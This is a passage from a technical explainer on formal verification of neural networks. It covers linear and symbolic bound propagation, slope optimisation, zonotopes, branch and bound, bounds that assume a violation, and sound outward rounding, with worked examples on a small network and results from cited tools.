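
maximum = c·x0 + d + ε·(|c1| + … + |cn|)

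minimum = c·x0 + d − ε·(|c1| + … + |cn|)

The verifier uses the maximum for U and the minimum for L. For U(x) = x1 + 2 on the square, the centre is the origin and ε is 1, so the maximum is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. If the sides of the box have different lengths, each |ci| is multiplied by its own radius.

Zhang and colleagues give a version for other balls, which replaces the sum of the |ci| with the Euclidean length of c for a ball that limits Euclidean distance, and with the largest |ci| for a ball that limits the sum of the absolute changes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) uses the same formula. The function x1 + x2 has a maximum of 2 on the square, about 1.41 on the disc of radius 1, and 1 on the diamond where |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1. The formula gives all three maxima exactly, so concretisation adds no error for the linear function itself.

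Symbolic bounds can also be nonlinear. CROWN, for example, can use quadratic functions, which follow an activation more closely. The definition of soundness stays the same, but finding the maximum over the ball becomes a non-convex problem in general. A numerical search that stops early returns a value below the maximum, and using that value as an upper bound would be unsound. Zhang and colleagues choose the quadratic bounds so that the problem is convex, and report that projected gradient descent then usually converges within a few iterations.

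### Choosing the slopes by optimisation

Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound lower line, but the slopes affect how tight the final bound is. In the difference h1 − h2, leaving the slope a of the lower line for h2 open gives

h1 − h2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1 − a·(x1 − x2)

= (0.5 − a)·x1 + (0.5 + a)·x2 + 1

On the square, the maximum is 2 for every a up to 0.5 and 1 + 2a beyond that. DeepPoly sets a = 0 and gets the exact answer, 2, while CROWN sets a = 1 and gets 3. The slope of a lower line can change an upper bound because the sign rule uses the lower line wherever a coefficient is negative.

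The best slope depends on the quantity being bounded. For a lower bound on h1 alone, slope 0 gives the exact minimum of 0 and slope 1 gives −2. For h1 − z1, whose minimum is also 0, slope 1 is exact and slope 0 gives −2. A verifier can use different slopes for the same ReLU in different passes because each pass is a separate proof.

The method α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient descent, moving any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back into it. LeCates and Wu write the search for the best lower bound as

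maximise over the slopes a: the minimum over x in X of L(x, a)

For the result to be sound, the inner minimum must be exact or underestimated, and the concretisation formula computes it exactly. The search for the outer maximum can be arbitrarily rough. If it stops after one step or gets stuck, the bound is looser but still sound, so soundness doesn't require proving anything about the optimiser.

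The choice of slope affects how large a radius can be certified. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, required the two lines to be parallel, which fixes the lower slope at u/(u − l). CROWN chose slopes according to area instead, and certified robustness over larger radii than Fast-Lin did, by about 20% on average for an MNIST network and 26% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. It took about 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

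These methods are still central to the field. According to LeCates and Wu, α-CROWN underlies both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools in the last two competitions before their paper appeared in March 2026. Both tools compute their bounds with the Python library auto_LiRPA, while LeCates and Wu's tool, Luna, implements α-CROWN in C++. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) calls DeepPoly one of the most widely used verifiers based on abstract interpretation.

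### Forward symbolic intervals

Verifiers can also propagate symbolic bounds forwards, from the network's inputs to its outputs. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes ReluVal, a verifier that stores a lower and an upper linear function of the inputs for each node. At an affine layer, ReluVal applies the sign rule immediately, building the new upper function from the old upper functions where the weight is positive and from the old lower functions where it is negative.

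In one example, a toy network steers an aircraft based on an intruder's distance x, which is between 4 and 6, and its approach angle y, which is between 1 and 5. The hidden nodes compute 2x + 3y and x + y. Both are always positive here, so they pass through the ReLUs unchanged. The output is their difference, x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16. Interval arithmetic gives the output a range of 0 to 22, which is too wide to prove that the steering angle stays below 20.

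ReluVal loses much of this advantage at an unstable ReLU. It replaces the lower function with 0 and, if the upper function can be zero or negative, replaces the upper function with its maximum. Both replacements are sound, but they discard the dependence on the inputs. On the small network both ReLUs are unstable, so h1 and h2 each get the constant bounds 0 and 2, and y again gets the interval [0, 4]. Keeping the upper functions unchanged would be unsound, because x1 + x2 for h1 and x1 − x2 for h2 add up to 2·x1, the unsound function from the start of this section.

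To recover tightness, ReluVal splits the input set and analyses each piece separately. Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, a verifier built on a logical solver. A later tool, Neurify, keeps sloped lines at unstable ReLUs, and Paulsen and Wang state that its bounds are tighter than ReluVal's.

With sloped lines, a forward pass also gets y ≤ x1 + 2 on the small network. The difference from backward substitution appears one layer later. In the full DeepPoly example, one output is

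s = ReLU(y) + ReLU(h1 − h2) + 1

Since y is never negative, its ReLU changes nothing. The difference h1 − h2 lies in [−2, 2], so its ReLU is at most 0.5·(h1 − h2) + 1. Backward substitution collects the terms before it replaces anything else:

s ≤ (h1 + h2) + 0.5·(h1 − h2) + 2 = 1.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 + 2

The coefficient of h2 is positive, so we need only its upper line. This gives s ≤ x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4, which is at most 5.5. A forward pass has already replaced h2 by its upper line in the bound for h1 + h2 and by its lower line in the bound for h1 − h2. No single value of h2 can match both lines, and combining them gives a looser bound.

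| Method | Upper bound for s |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 7 |
| Forward pass with sloped lines | 6 |
| Backward substitution | 5.5 |
| True maximum, at (1, 1) | 5 |

Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) describe this problem on a similar network in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*. They reduce it with a technique from NeuroDiff that treats selected unstable nodes as new variables. If h2 is kept as a variable, its two occurrences partly cancel and a single forward pass also gives 5.5. Each new variable makes the expressions longer, so the tool has to choose which nodes to treat this way.

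### Zonotopes

A zonotope represents each node by a single linear expression instead of two bounds. The expression contains the inputs and extra variables that range over [−1, 1] and stand for unknown errors. Singh and colleagues' DeepZ applies this representation to networks with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid activations. It proved robustness in 97% of its test cases for a network with 88,500 hidden units, in an average of 133 seconds.

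At an unstable ReLU, DeepZ encloses the function between two parallel lines and adds a new variable for the position between them. For the small network the lines are 0.5·z and 0.5·z + 1, so

h1 = 0.5·z1 + 0.5 + 0.5·e1

h2 = 0.5·z2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e2

with e1 and e2 in [−1, 1]. Soundness now means that for every x in X there are values of the extra variables that make all the expressions correct at once. At (1, 1), where h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, these values are e1 = 1 and e2 = −1.

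Adding the expressions gives y = x1 + 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2, which lies in [−1, 3]. Subtracting them gives h1 − h2 = x2 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2, which lies in [−2, 2], the exact range. Because each extra variable can take either sign, neither calculation requires choosing between an upper and a lower line, which removes a possible source of error. However, requiring the lines to be parallel loosens the lower bound on y to −1, while DeepPoly gets 0 because it can choose the slope freely.

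### Tangent lines for curved activations

For a ReLU, checking a few inequalities is enough to show that both lines are sound. An activation such as tanh is curved everywhere, and the lines that enclose it are usually tangents and chords. A tangent touches the curve at one point, but it is sound only if it stays on the correct side of the curve over the whole interval [l, u].

The function tanh is convex for negative z and concave for positive z. If l ≥ 0, the interval lies entirely on the concave part. A concave curve lies on or below all its tangents and on or above the chord between any two of its points, so any tangent is a sound upper line and the chord from l to u is a sound lower line. If u ≤ 0, the chord is a sound upper line and any tangent is a sound lower line.

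When the interval contains zero in its interior, an upper tangent needs more proof. The curve is concave for z ≥ 0, so a tangent at a point d ≥ 0 lies on or above it there, but the tangent may cross the curve to the left of zero. On [l, 0] the curve is convex, so the tangent's height above the curve is a concave function of z and is smallest at l or 0. That height is non-negative at 0, so we only need to check that the tangent is not below the curve at l.

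CROWN chooses d so that the tangent passes through the curve's left endpoint. *Certified but Private* (2026) uses the same condition and obtains the lower line by reflection. The equation for d has no simple solution, so Zhang and colleagues find d by binary search. If d would lie beyond u, they use the chord instead.

An approximate tangent point gives a sound upper bound only if the resulting line stays on or above the curve. On the interval [−1, 2], the exact tangent point is near d = 0.458, and tanh(−1) is about −0.762. The tangent at 0.46 is sound because its value at z = −1 is −0.760, just above the curve. The tangent at 0.45 has the value −0.770 there, so it is unsound, although it fails only for z below about −0.98. Tangent points further to the right give a higher line at l, so the search has to return the right-hand end of its final bracket.

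Each new activation function needs its own analysis of where it is convex and where it is concave. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) also has to bound the derivative of tanh, which is concave between about −0.66 and 0.66 and convex elsewhere. A rule written for tanh would place the change in curvature at zero and could put a tangent line on the wrong side of the curve.

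*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* offers a more general method. It approximates the activation by connected straight segments, shifts them to form envelopes below and above the curve, and constructs the relaxations from these. A line lies above the upper envelope everywhere if it does so at every corner and at both ends of the interval, so checking the line takes finitely many comparisons. Showing that the envelope itself never crosses the activation requires a mathematical proof.

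## Why every node's bounds must hold for every input

The two lines around an activation are guaranteed to enclose it only between l and u, and the bounds on later nodes depend on these lines. If the node can take even one value outside [l, u], the lines may fail to enclose the activation at that value. The verifier may then compute a wrong bound for the output and report a false proof.

### Outside the interval

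The upper line for an unstable ReLU, u(z − l)/(u − l), lies below the ReLU outside [l, u]. It is too low by δ·(−l)/(u − l) when z exceeds u by δ, and by δ·u/(u − l) when z is below l by δ. For example, the line for the interval [−1, 1] is 0.5·z + 0.5. At z = 2 it gives 1.5, but the ReLU is 2. At z = −2 it gives −0.5, but the ReLU is 0.

ReLU's lower line a·z is valid for every real z, so a wrong interval cannot make it unsound. A wrong interval can still make a lower bound on the output unsound, because the sign rule uses the upper line wherever that bound has a negative coefficient. Other activations may not have a lower line that is valid for every input. For tanh on [0, 2], the lower line is the chord, which is about 0.482·z. At z = −1, outside that interval, the chord gives −0.482, which is above the true value of −0.762.

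A wrong interval can also make a verifier treat an unstable ReLU as stable. Suppose z ranges over [−2, 2] but the verifier has computed [0.5, 1.5]. It then replaces ReLU(z) with z, which gives −2 at z = −2, where the ReLU gives 0. If it had computed [−1.5, −0.5], it would have replaced ReLU(z) with 0 and missed every positive value. Both replacements are still valid lower bounds on ReLU(z), but they are too low to be valid upper bounds. With interval bounds, both ends can be wrong, since the interval [0.5, 1.5] for z gives [0.5, 1.5] for h = ReLU(z), whose true range is [0, 2].

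The interval used to build a line must contain every value the verifier inserts into that line, and these need not be the node's own values. Kern and colleagues compute one interval for a node's lower function L and another for its upper function U, and build the upper line from the interval for U. This is sound because ReLU never decreases, so a node value v ≤ U(x) gives ReLU(v) ≤ ReLU(U(x)). Suppose U ranges over [−1, 2] while the node itself can be as low as −3. The upper line is then 2(z + 1)/3, which is correct when the verifier inserts U. If the verifier inserted the node's own value of −3, the line would give −4/3, which is not an upper bound because ReLU(−3) = 0.

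### How an inner error reaches the output

In the small network, z1 and z2 both range over [−2, 2]. Suppose a bug shrinks both intervals towards 0 by a fraction s, so that they become [−2(1 − s), 2(1 − s)]. The upper line for each ReLU is then 0.5·z + 1 − s. Everything after that is correct, and the verifier gets

y = h1 + h2

"≤" 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 2 − 2s

= x1 + 2 − 2s

which is at most 3 − 2s on the square. For the difference h1 − h2, with slope 0 for the lower line of h2, the same bug gives

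h1 − h2 "≤" 0.5·z1 + 1 − s

which is at most 2 − s. The true maximum of both expressions is 2.

| s | Interval for z1 and z2 | Upper bound for h1 + h2 | Upper bound for h1 − h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−2, 2] | 3 | 2 |
| 0.25 | [−1.5, 1.5] | 2.5 | 1.75 (false) |
| 0.5 | [−1, 1] | 2 | 1.5 (false) |
| 0.75 | [−0.5, 0.5] | 1.5 (false) | 1.25 (false) |

At s = 0.75 the verifier "proves" that y ≤ 1.8, but the input (1, 1) gives y = 2.

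At s = 0.5 the node bounds are wrong, but the output bound of 2 is true and equals the exact maximum. At (1, 1), the line for h1 gives 1.5, which is 0.5 too low, and the line for h2 gives 0.5, which is 0.5 too high, so the errors cancel. The symbolic bound x1 + 1 is sound for y on the whole square, although half of the inputs violate the bounds on z1 or z2.

The bound on h1 − h2 has no slack, so it becomes false as soon as s is above zero. At s = 0.01, z1 leaves its interval on only 0.01% of the square, but the verifier still derives the false bound h1 − h2 ≤ 1.995. The fraction of inputs that violate a node's bounds is therefore a poor indicator of whether the output bound is wrong.

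An error that is harmless at one layer can do damage at the next. The full DeepPoly example has the output ReLU(y) + ReLU(h1 − h2) + 1, whose true maximum is 5 and for which backward substitution gives 5.5. With z1 and z2 in [−1, 1], the case in which the bound on y was exact, the verifier computes [−1.5, 1.5] for h1 − h2. Its upper line for that ReLU is 0.5·(h1 − h2) + 0.75, and the output bound becomes

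1.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 + 1.75 "≤" x1 + 0.5·x2 + 2.75

which is at most 4.25. The input (1, 1) gives 5.

The original error affected this output in two ways. The wrong lines for h1 and h2 entered the final expression, which alone would have lowered the bound to 4.5. The verifier also used them to compute a wrong interval for h1 − h2, and the line built from that interval lowered the bound further, to 4.25. Large weights can also magnify an error. If a line is 0.01 too low at some input and its coefficient is 100, a later upper bound can be up to 1 too low there.

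### Sufficient but not necessary

Sound bounds at every node are sufficient for a sound output bound but not necessary. When s = 0.5, the output bound is sound even though the bounds on inner nodes are not. A verifier must still use sound bounds at every node, because it usually has no other way to guarantee that its output bound is sound.

The induction over the nodes needs every node's bounds to hold because a bounding rule guarantees a correct result only for points in the box it receives. If a node's value lies outside its bounds, the point lies outside the box and the guarantee no longer applies. The next bound might still be correct, as it was for y, but showing this required the formula for the true output. A verifier uses bounds because it doesn't have the true output range, so it can't make the same check.

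Requiring soundness at every node also allows one proof of each rule to cover all networks. If errors were acceptable whenever they cancelled later, approving a rule would require analysing every network that might use it.

In DeepPoly, the interval for each variable must also contain every value that the linear constraints allow, including values that the network never produces, as *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains. This is easier to establish than soundness itself because it depends only on the constraints, which the verifier has, and not on the unknown reachable set.

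### Two verifiers with deliberate bugs

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran a larger version of the shrinking experiment in *SoundnessBench*. Their benchmark consists of small networks with planted counterexamples that the usual attacks fail to find, so any claimed proof on one of these problems is false. They used four convolutional networks with 36 such problems and inserted bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

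One bug reduces the radius of the input ball from ε to (1 − s)ε and moves each inner bound a fraction s of the way towards the node's value on the unperturbed input. On the small network, the unperturbed input is the origin, where z1 and z2 are both 0, so the inner bounds shrink exactly as above. The input square now shrinks too, which lowers the bound on y to 3 − 3s. That bound is false once s exceeds one third.

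The other bug affects the search over subproblems that both tools run when their first bounds are inconclusive. The modified tools discard a random share of the new subproblems in every round, as if they had already proved those subproblems.

For each bug, Zhou and colleagues searched for the smallest fraction that produced at least one false proof and the smallest that produced a false proof on every problem for that network. Each cell below lists α,β-CROWN first and NeuralSAT second.

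| Network | Shrunk bounds: one false proof | Shrunk bounds: all false | Dropped subproblems: one false proof | Dropped subproblems: all false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.62, 0.33 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.43, 0.42 |
| 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.75, 0.62 | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.46 |
| 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 0.27, 0.26 | 0.55, 0.31 | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.40, 0.41 |
| 75 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 0.36, 0.35 | 0.39, 0.38 | 0.45, 0.44 | 0.46, 0.44 |

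The paper concludes that the benchmark can expose such bugs once they are large enough. The thresholds also show how much error can go unnoticed, since both tools could shrink every interval by a quarter without producing a false claim on these problems.

This is surprising because every planted counterexample lies at least 98% of the way from the centre of the ball to its edge, so shrinking the ball by 3% removes it from the set that the tool examines. The likely explanation is that the tool still has to prove the property on the rest of the ball within the 100-second time limit, and usually can't. On these networks, both tools without the bugs proved only 35% of the comparison problems, which had no planted counterexample. Loose bounds and slow searches can therefore hide an unsound step, and a faster or tighter verifier with the same bug might produce more false proofs.

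The thresholds at which dropping subproblems begins to produce false proofs all lie between 0.38 and 0.46. If each split creates two subproblems and the tool drops 40% of them, an average of 1.2 remain. The list of open subproblems then shrinks if the tool proves more than a sixth of those that remain. At 50%, splitting would no longer lengthen the list. This may be why false proofs begin a little below one half.

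### When bounds hold only on part of the input set

Dropping subproblems causes false proofs because the bounds in a subproblem hold only for some of the inputs. Branch and bound creates these subproblems. In the basic form described by Boetius and colleagues, the verifier keeps a list of boxes, called branches, that starts with the whole input set. It takes a branch from the list and computes output bounds for it. If the bounds prove the property for that branch, the verifier removes the branch. If they show that every input in the branch violates the property, it reports a violation. Otherwise it splits the branch and adds the parts to the list. The verifier must empty the list before reporting that the property holds.

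Splitting the small network's square at x1 = 0 gives the following bounds:

| Part | Interval for z1 and z2 | Upper line | Upper bound for y | True maximum of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0 | [−2, 1] | (z + 2)/3 | 4/3 | 1 |
| x1 ≥ 0 | [−1, 2] | 2(z + 1)/3 | 8/3 | 2 |

The bound for the whole square is the larger of the two halves' bounds, 8/3, which improves on the 3 that the verifier gets without splitting. If the verifier left out the right half, it would report y ≤ 4/3. Every bound it computed would be correct on the left half, but the reported bound would be false for the whole square, because y is 2 at (1, 1) in the right half. Splitting both halves again at x2 = 0 gives four parts and lowers the bound to 2.5.

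Each node bound in the table is guaranteed only for inputs in its branch. For example, z1 is at most 1 when x1 ≤ 0, but it can exceed 1 for other inputs. A verifier may therefore reuse a branch's bounds on any part of that branch, but not on a neighbouring one. Using the left half's interval for z1 on the right half would give h1 ≤ (z1 + 2)/3, which is at most 4/3, although h1 reaches 2 there.

According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing tools compute inner bounds once for the whole input set and reuse them for every subproblem, because recomputing them takes too long. This is sound, since bounds that hold for the whole set also hold for any part of it, but it gives looser bounds. For example, with the original interval [−2, 2] for z1 and z2, the upper bound on the right half is still 3.

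### Covering every input

The parts of a split must together contain the whole input set. They may overlap, since proving the property twice for the same input does no harm. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) splits a coordinate at a value c into the inputs with xᵢ ≥ c and those with xᵢ ≤ c, so inputs with xᵢ = c belong to both parts.

When an input set is split, a gap between the parts matters only if it contains possible inputs. Boetius and colleagues split the range of a whole-number variable at its midpoint, rounding down for the end of the lower range and up for the start of the upper one. For example, they would split an age range of 30 to 41 at 35.5, giving 30 to 35 and 36 to 41. This omits no inputs because there are no whole numbers between 35 and 36. If the variable could take fractional values, the same rule would omit every input between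 35 and 36.

A verifier can also split on an unstable ReLU, treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases. In one case the ReLU is exactly z and in the other it is exactly 0, so it needs no relaxation. Every input belongs to at least one of the cases. On the small network, splitting on both ReLUs gives four cases:

| Case | y |
|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 |
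| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 0 |

None of these expressions exceeds 2 on the square, which proves that y ≤ 2. Repeatedly halving the input box and computing interval bounds never proves this. But if the verifier omitted the case z1 ≤ 0, the rest of the proof would wrongly treat h1 as stable.

The condition z1 ≤ 0 cuts the square along a diagonal, so the remaining inputs no longer form a box. In Clip-and-Verify, Zhou and colleagues can use such a condition in two ways. They can bound a node directly over the inputs that satisfy it, or replace the box with the smallest box that contains those inputs. For the second method, they prove a formula that gives each new side from the extreme values of the other coordinates. For example, on the right half of the square, x1 is at least 0, so the condition x1 + x2 ≤ 0 means x2 is at most 0. The new box has x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [−1, 0].

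This box is sound, but it is loose because it still contains inputs that violate the condition, such as (1, −0.5). The formula would be unsound if it used the midpoint of x1 instead of its minimum, because it would then give x2 ≤ −0.5 and exclude the input (0.1, −0.2), which satisfies the condition.

After clipping the box, the verifier keeps the linear functions it has already computed and minimises or maximises them over the smaller box. Zhou and colleagues report that, for a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this takes about 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing the bounds from scratch. On some benchmarks, clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%.

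Some cases contain no inputs. In the part of the square where x1 ≥ 0.1, for instance, z1 and z2 cannot both be negative, because their sum is 2·x1. An empty case cannot contain a counterexample, so the verifier may count it as proved. Clip-and-Verify detects some empty cases by computing the minimum of a condition's left side over the box. If the left side must be at most zero but its minimum is positive, no input in the box satisfies the condition. The computed minimum must not exceed the true one, since an overestimate could make the verifier discard a case that contains a counterexample.

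### Bounds that assume a violation

Some methods tighten inner bounds by assuming that the property is false. This is a proof by contradiction, so the tightened bounds need to hold only for inputs that violate the property. The verifier uses these bounds to narrow down where such an input could be, and if none remains, the property is proved.

Let V be the set of inputs in X that violate the property. Bounds computed under the assumption of a violation must satisfy

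l ≤ v(x) ≤ u for every x in V.

Bounds that need to hold only on V, the set of inputs in X that violate the property, may exclude values that a node takes on other inputs. The induction for ordinary bounds also works with V in place of X, so sound rules that start from a box containing V give bounds that hold on V at every node. If these bounds show that every output on V satisfies the property, V must be empty, because every input in V violates it by definition.

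The property y ≤ 2.5 on the small network is a good example. It is true, but the ordinary symbolic bound x1 + 2 only proves y ≤ 3. A counterexample would need y > 2.5, and since y ≤ x1 + 2, it would also need x1 > 0.5. The verifier can therefore restrict the input set to x1 between 0.5 and 1, with x2 still between −1 and 1. On this smaller box, z1 and z2 lie in [−0.5, 2] and the upper line is 0.8·z + 0.4, so

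y ≤ 0.8·(z1 + z2) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8

which is at most 2.4. Any counterexample would have y > 2.5 and y ≤ 2.4 at once, so there is none. The verifier has proved y ≤ 2.5 without splitting.

The lower bound of −0.5 for z1 is wrong for half of the inputs with x1 ≤ 0. At (−1, −1), for example, z1 is −2. This does not affect the proof, because none of those inputs could be a counterexample. But the bounds are valid only for this property. If the verifier stored the bound z1 ≥ −0.5 and later used it to check whether z1 ≥ −1 everywhere, it would wrongly report that claim as proved. For the same reason, the calculation proves y ≤ 2.5 but not y ≤ 2.4. The bound of 2.4 holds on the restricted box, but inputs outside that box are known only to satisfy y ≤ 2.5.

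The same issue arises in classification, where a violation means that at least one rival class scores as high as the correct one. Bounds computed by assuming that one rival does this cannot be reused for another, so Yang and Li's tool, DeepSRGR, examines each rival class separately.

DeepSRGR finds the restricted bounds with linear programming, which minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the inputs fill the same square as in the small network and the property is that a margin is positive. DeepPoly first gives a lower bound of −0.5 for the margin. DeepSRGR then assumes that the margin is at most zero, which restricts x1 to [−1, 0] and x2 to [−1, −2/3], and narrows the interval of the only unstable ReLU from [−2, 2] to [−1/3, 1]. A second run of DeepPoly gives a lower bound of 0.25, which contradicts the assumption and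 proves the property.

Kotha and colleagues get similar bounds without a linear programming solver. Their method, INVPROP, expresses the property as f(x) > 0, so that every counterexample satisfies f(x) ≤ 0. For any number γ ≥ 0, this gives

v(x) ≥ v(x) + γ·f(x) for every x in V,

because γ·f(x) is zero or negative there. An ordinary lower bound on v + γ·f over the whole input set is therefore also a lower bound on v over V. This reduces the problem to bounding a slightly larger network. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary bound propagation, and a negative γ would make the inequality invalid.

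To apply this to the claim y ≤ 2.5, take f = 2.5 − y and bound x1 from below. Since y ≤ x1 + 2,

x1 + γ·(2.5 − y) ≥ (1 − γ)·x1 + 0.5·γ.

On the square, the lower bound for x1 is −1 at γ = 0, −0.25 at γ = 0.5, 0.5 at γ = 1 and 0 at γ = 2. All four bounds hold for every counterexample, and γ = 1 gives the restriction used above. The verifier can search for a good γ by gradient ascent, as with the slopes in α-CROWN. Stopping the search early makes the bound looser, but it is still sound.

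INVPROP also has to update the bounds more than once. In ordinary bound propagation, a node's bounds depend only on earlier nodes. But in INVPROP, an assumption about the output can affect the bounds in every layer, and tighter bounds in one layer can then tighten those in another. Repeating the updates is sound because each round starts from bounds that already hold for every input in V.

Both the input range and the output range matter in an example from Kotha and colleagues. A network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) for one input x between −2 and 2, and the task is to find which values x can have when the output lies between 1 and 1.02. The input range alone gives [−2, 2], and the output range alone gives only x ≤ 1.02. Together they give [0, 0.01], because the output is below 1 for negative x and equals 2x + 1 otherwise. The interval does not have to contain x = 1, because the output there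 is 3.

In tests, adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN helped on some problems that the tool could not otherwise solve. On a benchmark using an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, α,β-CROWN proved 48 of the 116 problems that were not already easy within five minutes, and with INVPROP it proved 6 more. On four MNIST networks with 50 images each, α,β-CROWN proved 154 cases robust with INVPROP and 149 without it, compared with 133 for DeepSRGR. α,β-CROWN with INVPROP averaged between 1 and 9 seconds per image, while the published times for DeepSRGR range from 13 minutes to two and a half hours.

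These conditional bounds are harder to test than ordinary ones. An ordinary bound can be shown to be unsound by finding one input in X for which the node's value lies outside the bound. For a bound that assumes a violation, that input must also be a counterexample. If the property is true, there are no counterexamples, so no input can reveal a bug in the code that computed the bound. The same bug could still lead the verifier to accept a false property as proved.

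## Rounding errors inside the verifier

The proofs in the previous sections assume exact arithmetic, but the verifier uses floating-point numbers and has to round most results. A rounded upper bound can be slightly below the exact one, so correct bounding rules can still produce unsound bounds. Here, bounds are sound if they contain the output of the real-valued network, which is the network computed without rounding. The rounding that occurs when the network itself runs is a separate problem.

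### How floating-point rounding works

A floating-point number is a whole number of limited length multiplied by a power of two. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits and the 32-bit format keeps 24. Neither can store 0.1 or 0.3 exactly. By default, the computer rounds each result to the nearest number it can store, and rounds a tie to the number whose last binary digit is zero. For numbers of ordinary size, one rounding changes a result by at most 2^−53 (about 1.1 × 10^−16) of its value in 64-bit arithmetic and 2^−24 (about 6 × 10^−8) of its value in 32-bit arithmetic.

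Just above 2^53, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so 2^53 + 1 lies halfway between two of them and rounds to 2^53. A verifier that adds the intervals [2^53, 2^53] and [1, 1] with this rounding gets [2^53, 2^53], which does not contain the exact sum. Outward rounding rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so it gives [2^53, 2^53 + 2], which contains the exact sum.

A later subtraction can make an error of 1 in 2^53 large relative to the result. Subtracting 2^53 from the two results gives [0, 0] and [0, 2]. The exact answer is 1, so a verifier using the first interval would wrongly certify that the result is at most 0.5.

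The same error occurs with ordinary weights, but it is much smaller. Suppose the first node of the small network were z1 = 0.1·x1 + 0.7·x2, with each weight stored as the nearest 64-bit number. The exact maximum on the square is the sum of the two stored weights. Rounding to nearest gives an upper bound about 2.8 × 10^−17 below that sum, so z1 exceeds the bound at (1, 1).

Rounding errors also accumulate. The worst-case error in a weighted sum of n terms is roughly the sum of the terms' absolute values multiplied by n times the relative error of one rounding. For 784 pixels, this multiplier is about 5 × 10^−5 in 32-bit arithmetic and 9 × 10^−14 in 64-bit. Many margins are far larger than the resulting error, but a verifier reports a proof even when its lower bound is only slightly above zero.

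Requiring the bound to exceed a small threshold instead of zero is sound only if someone has proved that the accumulated error stays below that threshold. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, argue that ad hoc patches and parameter tuning cannot solve the problem.

### Rounding intervals outward

Interval bounds need only a small change to each rule. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, use these rules for addition and subtraction:

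[l, u] + [l′, u′] = [l + l′ rounded down, u + u′ rounded up]

[l, u] − [l′, u′] = [l − u′ rounded down, u − l′ rounded up]

The multiplication rule changes in the same way. ReLU needs no rounding, because max(0, l) is either 0 or l.

A verifier must also account for rounding in the input set. The 64-bit floating-point number nearest to 0.3 is slightly less than 0.3, so a verifier that stores a radius of 0.3 as that number analyses a ball that is slightly too small.

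The induction over the nodes still holds with outward rounding, because outward rounding only widens intervals. The order in which the verifier adds the terms affects the interval's width, but the interval contains the exact sum in any order, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) state in *No Soundness in the Real World*.

In the centre and radius form of the affine rule, rounding the centre shifts the whole interval. The verifier must therefore bound the rounding error in the centre and add that bound to the radius, as well as rounding the radius up.

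### Rounding linear bounds and zonotopes

No single rounding direction is safe for a coefficient in a linear bound, because rounding the coefficient up raises the bound where its variable is positive and lowers it where the variable is negative.

Rounding can make a bounding line unsound. On the right half of the small network's square, z1 lies in [−1, 2], and the upper line for its ReLU is 2(z + 1)/3. The nearest 64-bit floating-point number to 2/3 is slightly too small. With that number as both slope and intercept, the line is about 1.1 × 10^−16 below the ReLU's exact value of 2 at z = 2, so it is no longer an upper bound.

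GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, solves this by replacing each coefficient with an interval, so each bound represents a set of linear functions (*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, 2020). In the example, the slope becomes a narrow interval that contains 2/3. Backward substitution multiplies and adds these intervals with outward rounding, and concretisation uses the least favourable value in each interval.

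If a coefficient's interval contains both negative and positive numbers, the sign rule does not determine whether to substitute the node's upper or lower function. The verifier can still bound the term soundly by multiplying the coefficient's interval by the node's concrete interval.

For zonotopes, DeepZ also uses interval coefficients. Szász and colleagues report that DeepZ adds a widening step taken from earlier work on program analysis. In 64-bit arithmetic, each addition widens the result on both sides by 2^−52 times the magnitude of each operand, plus the smallest positive number the format can store. For the sum 2^53 + 1, this adds at least 2 on each side. Outward rounding alone is enough for the real-valued network, and the extra width is meant to cover rounding that happens when the network runs.

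### What outward rounding costs

How much wider the bounds become depends heavily on the number format. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) ran GPUPoly on the full test sets of five image classifiers. The table gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly and GPUPoly proved robust. Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters.

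| Test set | 64-bit analysis | 32-bit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 74.46% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 54.54% | 0.00% |

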